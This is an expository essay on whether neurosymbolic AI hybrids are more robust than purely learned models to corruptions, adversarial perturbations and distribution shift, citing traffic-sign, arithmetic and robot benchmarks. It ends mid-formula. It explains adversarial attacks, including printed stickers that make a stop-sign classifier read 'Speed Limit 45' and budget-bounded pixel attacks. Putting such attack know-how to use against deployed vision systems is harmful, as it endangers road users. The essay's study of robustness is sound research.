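# Does pairing symbolic models with machine learning make AI systems more robust to small changes in their data?

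## Why small input changes matter, and what a symbolic component adds

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines a learned component with a symbolic one. The learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data. The symbolic component holds knowledge that people can write down and inspect, such as rules or a store of facts, and applies it by logic or by probabilistic inference over logic. A system in which both components jointly produce the output is a hybrid system. Researchers' reasons for building hybrids include transparency and the ability to learn from less data. They also hope that hybrids will be more robust, meaning that they lose less accuracy than purely learned systems when their inputs change slightly.

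Stickers on a stop sign can make a neural network mistake it for a speed limit sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 17 common US road signs, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers, printed it and stuck it on a real stop sign. The stickers look like graffiti, and a driver can still read the sign. In photographs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the network output "Speed Limit 45" every time. In video from a moving car, it gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without the stickers, it labelled the sign correctly in every image, so distance and angle can't explain the errors.

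The set-up favoured the attackers, who had full access to the network's internals and cropped every image by hand. With a randomised crop, the network output the attackers' chosen label about 70% of the time, though it still got the sign wrong about 90% of the time. Production cars have also been harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods for hiding a sign, including the sticker method, on four commercial car models. The attacks never worked in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. This is partly because once one of these cars has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. A car can therefore resist most of these attacks even if its network is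 easy to fool on its own.

### Kinds of change

The stickers are an adversarial perturbation, a small change that someone makes to an input so that a model will fail. Fog, motion blur or sensor noise would be a corruption, a change that nobody designed to cause an error. Evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that random noise does not deliberately exploit a model's internal structure but an attacker can, so a system that copes well with noise may still fall to an attack.

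Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Knowledge as Invariance* (Sagel, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example from earlier work. A network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand. It is likely to use the grass and sand as cues, which fail when a cow is photographed on a beach.

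It also matters what exactly has changed. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer. Sagel and colleagues describe an approach that lets the inputs vary between training and use but assumes that the link from input to answer stays fixed:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

The stickered stop sign fits this description, since the picture has changed but what the driver must do hasn't. When a car is moved from Germany to the United States, the link between a sign's shape and its meaning changes, however clearly the camera shows the sign, because speed-limit signs are round in Germany and rectangular in the United States. Fixed explicit knowledge helps when only the picture changes, but it becomes a liability once the link between shape and meaning changes. Most claims that hybrids are more robust concern the first kind of change.

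Two numbers describe how a system copes. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unchanged test data. Accuracy under change is its accuracy on the same test data after a stated change. For Eykholt's stop sign, clean accuracy was 100%; with stickers it was zero in the still photographs and at most 15.2% in the video. (Those figures cover one sign and one attack, and later work on learned models supplies much broader ones.)

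Some researchers fold the two numbers into one. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, who built a hybrid for road signs, use a weighted average. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, then

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \pi \times \text{accuracy under attack} + (1-\pi) \times \text{clean accuracy}$$

Which system is more accurate overall can depend on $\pi$, the share of inputs that attackers have altered. In an invented example, a plain network scores 98% on clean inputs and 40% under attack, while a hybrid scores 95% and 70%. The hybrid is more accurate overall only if attackers have altered more than one input in eleven. Judging a claim of robustness therefore requires accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

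### A small traffic-sign ontology

The symbolic component needs something to reason about, and pixels won't do. In many hybrids it works on concepts. A concept is a human-named intermediate property, such as "octagonal", that the learned component predicts and the symbolic component reasons over. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) sorts the concepts for German traffic signs into shape, colour and symbol. Four kinds of sign are enough for an example:

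| Class | Shape | Colour | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | octagon | red | the word "STOP" |
| Yield | inverted triangle | white with a red border | none |
| Speed limit | circle | white with a red border | a number |
| Priority road | diamond | yellow with a white border | none |

A rule is an if-then statement over such terms, and its direction matters. "If it is a stop sign, it is octagonal" makes the octagon a necessary condition, so a sign without one cannot be a stop sign. "If it is octagonal, it is a stop sign" makes the octagon a sufficient condition, so an octagon is enough to identify a stop sign. Both rules are true. A white face with a red border is necessary for both yield and speed limit signs, so it is not sufficient to identify either.

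An ontology is a formal description of the classes and relations in a domain, with axioms from which further facts follow. Adding a few axioms turns the table into an ontology. These axioms are that no sign belongs to more than one of the four classes, that every sign has exactly one shape, and that stop signs and yield signs both belong to a wider class of signs that require a driver to give way.

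A knowledge graph is a store of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation, such as (sign 17, has shape, octagon) or (sign 17, stands at, Mill Lane junction). *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2024) describes what reasoning software can do with an ontology and a knowledge graph, using the standard Web Ontology Language (OWL). If sign 17 is a stop sign, the software can infer that drivers must give way there, so nobody has to enter that fact by hand. It can also check whether facts are consistent. Suppose the graph records that sign 17 is an octagon, but the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The ontology's axioms require a speed-limit sign to be a circle and allow a sign only one shape, so the facts contradict each other, and the software can discard the prediction while the system is running.

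Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. One group in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar of 34 specialists, treats ontologies and knowledge graphs as equivalent. Distinguishing between them is more useful for robustness, because a false axiom damages every answer that depends on it, while a false fact about sign 17 may damage only the answers about that sign.

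Put together, the parts form a pipeline. Corallo and colleagues write it as

$$x \;\rightarrow\; p(z \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ stands for the concepts, and a fixed symbolic program performs the last step. Their illustration is arithmetic: a network recognises the digits in two images, and the program adds them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) has a driving version, in which the concepts can be the objects in a scene and the reasoning layer works out an action that complies with traffic regulations. There are other places to put the symbolic component, but this arrangement is the one behind most of the arguments about robustness.

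Training the concept detectors is harder than the diagram suggests. On real roads, the octagon and the word "STOP" always appear together, so a network could learn to report "octagon" when it detects the lettering, and ordinary test photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Attack logics, not outputs* addresses this by generating 7,227 artificial images that freely mix shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

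### Where the idea comes from

Artur d'Avila Garcez, who has worked on such systems for more than twenty years, traced their history in a talk that Hitzler and colleagues summarise. In the early 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nervous activity as a logical calculus. Alan Turing proposed a type of neural network in 1948, and in 1952 John von Neumann lectured on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, a problem close to this one. After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which publicly launched artificial intelligence, the field split into symbolic and neural camps, and d'Avila Garcez thinks the split delayed progress. Small-scale work on reconnecting them continued, and deep learning renewed interest in it. DeepProbLog, a 2018 framework that lets neural networks supply probabilities to a logic program, is now the most popular of its kind, according to Corallo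 and colleagues. The field also has its own conference and journal. Ontologies have played a smaller part than one might expect. A survey of 476 papers combining machine learning with web-based knowledge technologies found only 20 that mention using reasoning for inference. Herron and colleagues located 17 of these, of which 5 used OWL reasoning.

### The proposal and the first objection

Gürel and colleagues make the case for robustness using the example of a network that recognises stop signs. They add a separate detector for octagons, which could use older computer-vision techniques, and the rule "A stop sign should be of an octagon shape". If the network labels a rectangular speed-limit sign as a stop sign, the label conflicts with the rule, and the system can try to correct it.

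Eykholt's stickers cause the opposite mistake, which that rule doesn't catch. The network labeled a stop sign "speed limit", and a rule about what stop signs look like applies only to signs labeled as stop signs. Catching the error takes the reverse rule (octagons are stop signs) or a rule about the shape of speed-limit signs. So even in the most favorable example, adding domain knowledge helps only if it covers the mistake that actually occurs.

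The example illustrates two claims. The stronger one is that rules keep the output steady. A rule about octagons contains no pixels, so a sticker cannot alter it, and the answer will be right as long as the concepts are identified correctly. Likewise, once a sentence has been translated into a logical formula, its original wording no longer affects what follows from it. The weaker claim is that rules expose contradictions even when some of the concepts are wrong. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, relies on the weaker claim when it argues that defences built from data alone lack the reasoning ability to detect illogical predictions. Robustness remains a standard argument for combining rules with machine learning, and *REASON* (2026) lists it among the reasons for building such systems even though the paper is about making them run faster.

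Sceptics first reply that the rules operate only on the learned component's output. Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, used a toy example to show that correct knowledge can even make matters worse. When an attack makes a network misread one digit, a true constraint linking two digits can cause an error in the other as well. Corallo and colleagues object to the habit of calling hybrids robust by design. In the attacks they study, the attacker leaves the rules unchanged. Altering the image is enough because it alters the concepts, and the program then applies the rules correctly to false premises.

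Text-based hybrids have the same weak point. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) examined LINC, a system in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a solver works out the answer. LINC was more robust than the purely neural methods in the comparison but less accurate, and it lost performance mainly because its translations were inconsistent. The supporters' argument about wording holds only after the translation step, so it doesn't address this problem.

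This reply narrows the proposal but doesn't refute it. In the stop-sign case, much depends on whether the octagon detector still works with the stickers on the sign. A detector that follows the sign's outline plausibly would, because the stickers don't cover the edge, but one that shares most of its layers with the attacked network might well fail too. Gürel and colleagues assume in their theory that, given the true answer, the models make independent errors on both attacked and clean inputs. That is a strong assumption, and much of the disagreement about hybrids is about how often something like it holds.

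Symbolic systems can also be fragile. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists "brittleness" when information is incomplete as one of the severe limits of symbolic AI, and Hitzler and colleagues describe symbolic systems as often brittle in uncertain or noisy settings. The small ontology above shows why. If the program requires an octagon, red paint and the word "STOP" before it concludes "stop", snow over the lettering blocks the conclusion, even though a driver would know to stop from the outline alone. Looser rules, or rules with probabilities attached, reduce this problem but give weaker guarantees.

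*Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, is more critical. It argues that symbolic components are fragile under noisy visual input, and that the neural part comes to dominate until the symbolic layer is just a filter applied afterwards. It also reports that a hybrid for answering questions about video scored 74.1% on predicting what happens next and 42.2% on what would have happened under different circumstances. That comparison shows the effect of harder questions, so it doesn't test the claim about noise.

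Wrong facts can do more damage than missing ones. Hitzler and colleagues warn that a knowledge graph can become outdated, which can lead to contradictory predictions. If an American car used the German ontology, the consistency check would reject every correctly recognised speed-limit sign for being the wrong shape.

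## Choosing the change to test, and what learned models lose to it

A classifier can cope with fog and fail on stickers, so calling it "robust" is informative only if we name the change. Researchers often leave the change unnamed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) study systems that learn by trial and error, and object that people call methods robust to "distributional shift" after testing only a few particular changes. They ran three standard algorithms in a small grid world, altering one part of the set-up at a time, and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part they altered.

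The change to the data should also either leave the right answer the same or alter it in a way the tester can work out. Testers can easily alter the answer without noticing, and the test then counts correct responses as errors.

### Corruptions at graded severity

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern for corruption tests in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They used software to add noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 19 corruptions, each at five severities. The original labels still apply, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) summarises the early finding that models with high accuracy on clean images can still degrade under common corruptions.

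If an image is damaged enough, its label no longer applies. *SwordBench* leaves out the fifth severity level on the grounds that it alters the images too drastically. In its tests of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise, the grain in photographs taken in poor light, does so from severity 4.

Newer models still lose accuracy to such changes, though often not to the ones that look worst. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It used 49 kinds of change, most at low, medium and high severity, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 869 questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding. The models answered 85% to 91% of the questions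 correctly on clean pictures. Most mild corruptions lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less, but the worst setting for each model lowered it by 26 to 34 points.

Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which leaves the picture easy to recognise, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses came from resampling, which changes a picture's resolution, and from elastic distortion. A resizing step in a system's preprocessing could therefore do more harm than bad weather, and a test that covers only noise and fog would miss it.

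Inverting the colours lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points, and turning the picture upside down hurt performance more than nearly all the severe corruptions. Some of the loss is probably an artefact of the test, because the expected answers stayed fixed even though "what colour is the car?" has a different right answer in the inverted picture. Tests on traffic signs need even more care, because mirroring turns "keep left" into "keep right" and a shift of hue can turn a red border blue.

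Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without the picture, a check worth copying. The models then scored roughly 38% to 45% on MMBench from the wording alone, so the worst change removed between 55% and 76% of what the picture had contributed. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test, the worst losses were only 6 to 15 points, but the pictures had added only 7 to 17 points to begin with. These small losses don't show robustness, because a model that makes little use of the picture loses little when the picture changes.

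Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found a similar weakness one stage earlier, in the models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They examined six large models of this kind from OpenAI and Meta. Ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and changes to brightness or contrast, shifted the numbers and lowered accuracy in the applications that relied on them. A hybrid whose concept detectors use the output of such a model would have the same problem.

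### Adversarial perturbations within a budget

To test adversarial perturbations, the tester has to limit how far the attacker may change an input and choose a way to measure the change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review, give the usual definition. Write $x$ for the image as a list of $D$ pixel values and $r$ for the change to it. The attacker looks for the $r$ that makes the model's error on $x + r$ as large as possible, subject to

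$$\|r\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{D} |r_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The norm $\|r\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. With $p = 2$ the norm is ordinary distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and the $\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. On a scale of 0 to 255, an attacker with a budget of 8 under the $\infty$ norm can shift every value by up to 8 steps. A person would hardly notice, which justifies keeping the label.

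Such small shifts do damage because they add up. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight of size $w$ and sums the results. An attacker who moves all $D$ values by $\epsilon$, each in the harmful direction, shifts the total by $D\epsilon w$. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by only about $\sqrt{D}\,\epsilon w$. With 10,000 values, the attack therefore moves the total about a hundred times as far as random noise of the same size. The same contrast holds for deep networks, although they aren't linear. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most networks can withstand a great deal of random noise, but that an attacker can find a tiny change that alters the answer for virtually any image a network classifies correctly.

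The discovery undermined the common belief that a network's layers turn an image into abstract features much as people do. It also began a long contest between people who design attacks and people who design defences. A weak attack misses errors that a better one would find, so the accuracy measured under any one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack.

A good result also applies only to the chosen norm and budget. Showing that a model resists every 8-step change is no evidence that it resists Eykholt's stickers, which cover part of a sign but turn red pixels black or white, a change of far more than 8 steps.

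### Altered numbers and wording

For text, the best-known evidence comes from school arithmetic. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from an older test, GSM8K, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The 25 language models tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took these results as a sign that language models repeat familiar patterns and do not reason.

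A symbolic template keeps the logic of a problem and leaves the details open. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce one about a cook who peels $N_1$ shrimps a minute and sautés $N_2$ of them at a time, each batch taking $T$ minutes. The time she needs for a given total is

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{total}}{N_1} + \frac{\text{total}}{N_2} \times T$$

With $N_1 = 6$, $N_2 = 30$, $T = 10$ and a total of 120, the answer is 60 minutes. If the total is 180, the answer is 90 minutes. The template lists the permitted values and requires both $N_1$ and $N_2$ to divide the total exactly. These conditions allow 2,096 sets of numbers, not counting changes to the cook's name or the food. The formula gives the right answer for every variant.

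How much of the 2024 result holds is disputed, even for the models originally tested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of them on the changed names and numbers, accounting for the fact that variants of one problem are not independent evidence. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote, and correcting for that removed the effect in 4 of the 8. So part of the reported fragility came from harder arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the irrelevant-clause test, and their models are all older ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

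Newer models hold up much better on these problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 originals. A language model generated increasingly altered versions of them, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of these versions, for instance because the meaning had changed. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, weighted toward the more heavily altered versions.

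| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, neither of which is at today's frontier, lose almost nothing to rewording, typing errors or irrelevant text. An added instruction that contradicts the task still hurts their performance, and they also do badly when the right response is to refuse. Golsefid rewrote some problems so that they rested on an impossible premise, and three of the four models flagged it in no more than 8% of cases. In the other cases, they typically did the calculation and returned a number. A consistency check over explicit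 facts could in principle catch this kind of error.

The drop still appears in some tests. Every model that *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested on GSM-Symbolic scored lower there than on GSM8K, although after Długosz's analysis a small drop on those variants is weak evidence of anything. The content of the irrelevant text also matters. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), filler that contained digits lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, while filler without digits had no measurable effect. Clauses designed to look relevant lowered scores by one and a half to two times as much as the filler with digits. A test that uses bland filler will therefore overstate a model's robustness.

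Random sampling can also overstate a model's robustness. Mondorf and colleagues search a template for the variants that a particular model is likely to get wrong. They collect 200 responses in which the model solved other variants of the same problem, then measure how far its internal activations on a new variant are from those in the 200 responses. The larger the distance, the more likely an error. The search changes the names and numbers one slot at a time and keeps the variants with the largest distance. For models from 2024, performance fell by up to five times as much on these variants as on random ones. The method is close to an adversarial test, except that the attacker may use only well-formed problems.

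School arithmetic is now too easy to distinguish the best models, so *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to olympiad mathematics. The competition uses 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the inputs. This lets the organisers generate as many variants as they like by changing numbers, names, wording or setting, or by adding distractions and typing errors. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict, partly from the model's internal activations, whether it will also solve the variants. Guessing gives 50%. The organisers' two early baselines reached about 58% and 69%, and they plan to publish the final results in December 2026.

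The published examples of failure include recent models. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one geometry problem after it was rephrased, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another problem after typing errors were added. The organisers chose these cases to show that their variants can mislead strong models. We can't estimate average losses from single problems, but these two show that rewording can still lower a recent model's score.

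A template can also produce wrong answers if its program doesn't handle every allowed input. One of the published programs takes the three sides of a triangle and computes the length of a segment as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms; the answer is $m + n$. For sides of 108, 126 and 39, the length is 702/49 and the answer is 751. But the program only tries denominators up to 999. Sides of 101, 120 and 40 satisfy the stated conditions and give a denominator of 448,709, so the program would return a wrong answer, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Unless the organisers filter the inputs further, errors in the answer key would cause some of the apparent fragility on such a problem.

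### Moved objects and changed conditions for robots and vehicles

Adding or rearranging objects shows whether a system has learned a task or just one arrangement of it. The tester uses a program to build the new scene and recomputes the answer where necessary, for example when two more digits change the sum. Adding objects also increases the chance of an error, because a network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, reads all ten digits correctly only about 90% of the time. Even a perfect rule for adding the digits can't correct the misread ones. Golsefid cites earlier work in which shuffling the premises of a deduction, which doesn't change the conclusion, was alone enough to lower accuracy by more than 30%.

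The broadest recent measurements come from robotics. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many robot policies (the learned systems that turn camera images and instructions into movements) now succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) helps explain some of those scores. When the experimenters removed the target object, policies still made the grasping movement, and replacing the instruction with meaningless tokens barely changed how the policies moved.

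The benchmark has 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. They cover objects, cameras, obstacles, the robot's state, the execution of its actions and the wording of instructions. A moved basket must still be within reach, and a blocked path must leave another way round. To check this, the researchers ran every altered task twice in each of six rounds of review, watched more than 82 hours of video, and corrected or removed any task that failed, leaving 1,648 altered tasks. They then tested 17 policies on versions of eight held-out tasks.

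Under normal conditions the policies succeeded 64% to 98% of the time. Changes made beforehand lowered their success rates by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made during the task lowered them by 17 to 33. Success under normal conditions was a poor guide to how the policies ranked under changes. FastWAM did better than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but worse under the changes made beforehand (55.9% against 66.7%). The effect also varied widely with the type of change. Rewording the instruction did little harm to most policies, but one fixed change to how the robot executes its actions left 15 of the 17 at 5% or below, with the other two at 72% and 87%.

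Success also depended on when the change happened, even if the change was otherwise the same. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of trials when the receiving object was in a new position from the start, and in 29% when the object moved partway through. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6% of trials when the change was present from the start and in 61% when it came partway through.

Combined changes seem worse still. OpenVLA-OFT scored 70% under one change and 94% under another. If the two acted independently, it would score roughly 66% under both, but it scored 12.5%, and four other policies did about as badly. But the test used eight tasks and all five policies scored close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible, not just harder.

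The scheme that Wibowo and colleagues propose for vehicles helps distinguish kinds of change. A dirty lens changes what the system observes, a wet road changes how the car responds to the brakes, and a delay in the controls changes how its decisions take effect. A stop sign still means stop in all three cases, but moving the car from Germany to the United States is a different kind of change and needs a separate test. A vehicle test also has to include the whole system, because production cars resisted most of the attacks that fool a sign classifier on its own.

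### What training alone recovers

A hybrid has to beat more than an untreated network, because there are several remedies that involve no symbolic component. The simplest is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Adversarial training goes further and generates the worst alteration during training. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + r,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

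where $L$ is the error on the altered input. The inner maximum is the attack defined earlier, so the method prepares the network for one norm and one budget.

The robot study gives the clearest figures for training on altered examples. Its researchers trained π0.5 further on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations for each, under five kinds of change. On new tasks with the same kinds of change, success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. The gain for the other four kinds averaged under 9 points, and after a change of camera calibration the retrained policy still succeeded only 21% of the time. Cosmos Policy, without any of this training, succeeded 57% of the time after the same change.

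The benefit can also be limited to the kinds of changes used in training. One version of OpenVLA-OFT had extra training on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0* it averaged 59.2% under changes made beforehand, against 59.3% for a version trained jointly on the four original task collections. A hybrid would therefore have a real advantage if it beat an augmented network on changes that were new to both.

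In text, Mondorf and colleagues found that training on the hard variants from their search improved robustness more consistently than training on easy ones. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) describes a method that trains a model specifically on the logical relations between the quantities in a problem. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic from 52.9% to 79.6%, compared with 70.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions. Two other small models scored 8 to 10 points higher with this method than with ordinary training. These are gains in accuracy on changed problems, and some of the improvement may come from better arithmetic, since every model still did worse on the variants than on GSM8K. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), handing the calculation to a Python interpreter instead made a model less robust to changed names and numbers.

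For images, Liu and colleagues propose further training that makes their six models' outputs steadier without making them less useful. Adversarial training can also help with changes that no attacker chose. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders, the parts of a model that convert pictures into numbers, and found that the AdvXL family of adversarially trained encoders withstood common corruptions better than other robust encoders. However, the paper measures the accuracy lost between the mildest and harshest corruption, which leaves out any accuracy lost between a clean picture and a mildly corrupted one.

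Larger models and more pre-training help unevenly. In Golsefid's results, the stronger language models hardly react to changes that badly hurt the weaker ones. Size made little difference among the vision-language models: the worst setting lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 26 points and the 30-billion-parameter one's by 29. The benefit for robot models is somewhere in between. π0.5 and its predecessor π0 lose about the same number of points to changes made beforehand, but π0.5 starts much higher, so its relative loss (the share of clean accuracy that the change removes) is 29%, against 39% for π0. A hybrid therefore has very little room to improve on the best learned models in rewritten school arithmetic. It has far more room with distorted images, changed cameras and combinations of changes, where failures usually come from the learned component's perception.

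## Choosing where the symbolic component goes

A designer can put the rule "stop signs are octagonal" in at least four places. The rule can shape the network's training without being used afterward, compute the answer from the concepts the network detects, weigh the outputs of several detectors against one another, or check the network's answer. In all four, a changed image reaches the learned component first. The rule can correct any resulting error only if it is still used during prediction and there is something to compare the error with.

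### Rules as a penalty during training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A designer can add a term that grows when the outputs break a rule:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + w \times \text{rule penalty}$$

The number $w$ sets how much the rule counts during training. After training, the network goes from image to answer without applying the rule.

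Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a penalty called semantic loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to a yes-or-no statement $X_i$, let $\alpha$ be the rule, and let $\mathbf{x} \models \alpha$ mean that an assignment $\mathbf{x}$ of true and false to all the statements satisfies the rule. Then

$$L^s(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{\mathbf{x} \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

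The sum is the probability that the rule holds, assuming the statements are independent and each is true with the probability the network gives it. Suppose the network gives "octagon" 0.8 and "circle" 0.3, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. The rule holds if the sign is an octagon and not a circle (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or a circle and not an octagon (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). The sum is 0.62 and the penalty, using natural logarithms, is 0.48. Outputs of 0.95 for "octagon" and 0.05 for "circle" would lower the penalty to 0.10, but so would the reverse, because the penalty is low for any answer consistent with the rule, whichever shape the sign really has.

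The penalty doesn't depend on the right answer, so a designer can compute it on unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With only 100 labelled digits, the penalty raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A generic penalty on undecided outputs, with no logic in it, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from using the unlabelled images rather than from the rule. When every training image had a label, the rule made no real difference.

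A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network obeys the rule. In another test, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a valid path between the two end points. The penalty raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%, but the other 30% of outputs still broke the rule, even on unchanged data.

Semantic loss adds no computation at prediction time. During training, summing over the permitted assignments one by one soon becomes impractical, so Xu and colleagues first compile the rule into a circuit that multiplies and adds probabilities. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, though some rules are hard to compile.

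Logic Tensor Networks let a rule be partly true. In the version that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe, each property in a rule can be a neural network whose output is a truth value between 0 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ are two truth values, their recommended operators are

$$\text{not } a = 1 - a, \qquad a \text{ and } b = ab, \qquad a \text{ or } b = a + b - ab, \qquad \text{if } a \text{ then } b = 1 - a + ab$$

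If a network gives "stop sign" 0.9 and "octagonal" 0.2, the rule "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal" has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. To score the rule over $n$ signs with truth values $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they use

$$\text{for all} = 1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the lowest value. Three signs that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.70 for $p = 1$ and 0.59 for $p = 2$. A designer who expects exceptions in the data would choose a low $p$. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes learning in these networks as optimisation under logical rules relaxed into a loss function.

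Training can raise the 0.28 by increasing "octagonal" or by reducing "stop sign", and nothing in the formula determines which was wrong. Xu and colleagues object to partial truth for a different reason, which is that the penalty depends on how someone writes the rule. If "octagonal" has a truth value of 0.5, "octagonal and octagonal" has 0.25, although the two statements mean the same thing. Semantic loss gives them the same penalty. However, according to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which has no variables, so a rule about all signs has to be written out for each sign.

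Researchers also call this kind of training "knowledge injection", but Herron and colleagues point out that the phrase can instead refer to turning the entries of a knowledge graph into vectors (lists of numbers) and feeding them into a language model, typically during further training. Several papers report improvements from this. Another group repeated the published experiments for several such methods and concluded that the injected vectors had the same effect as random noise. Herron and colleagues suspect that the knowledge lies in the relations between vectors, so one vector on its own contains little of use. Anyone who claims that injected knowledge makes a model more robust should therefore run a control that injects noise.

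With a training penalty, no rule acts on the network's output when it processes a foggy image, so the trained system is strictly no longer a hybrid. The penalty is most likely to help if a designer computes it on unlabelled foggy images during training. Even then, it could make the network more confident in an answer that satisfies the rules but is wrong. The method requires little expert work beyond writing down the rules and choosing $w$.

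### A concept predictor followed by a fixed program

The pipeline from image to concepts to answer keeps the rules in use after training. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built one by extending ProbLog, a language for writing logic programs whose facts have probabilities, so that a network can supply some of them. If $z$ is a complete assignment of values to the concepts, the probability of an answer $y$ for an input $x$ is

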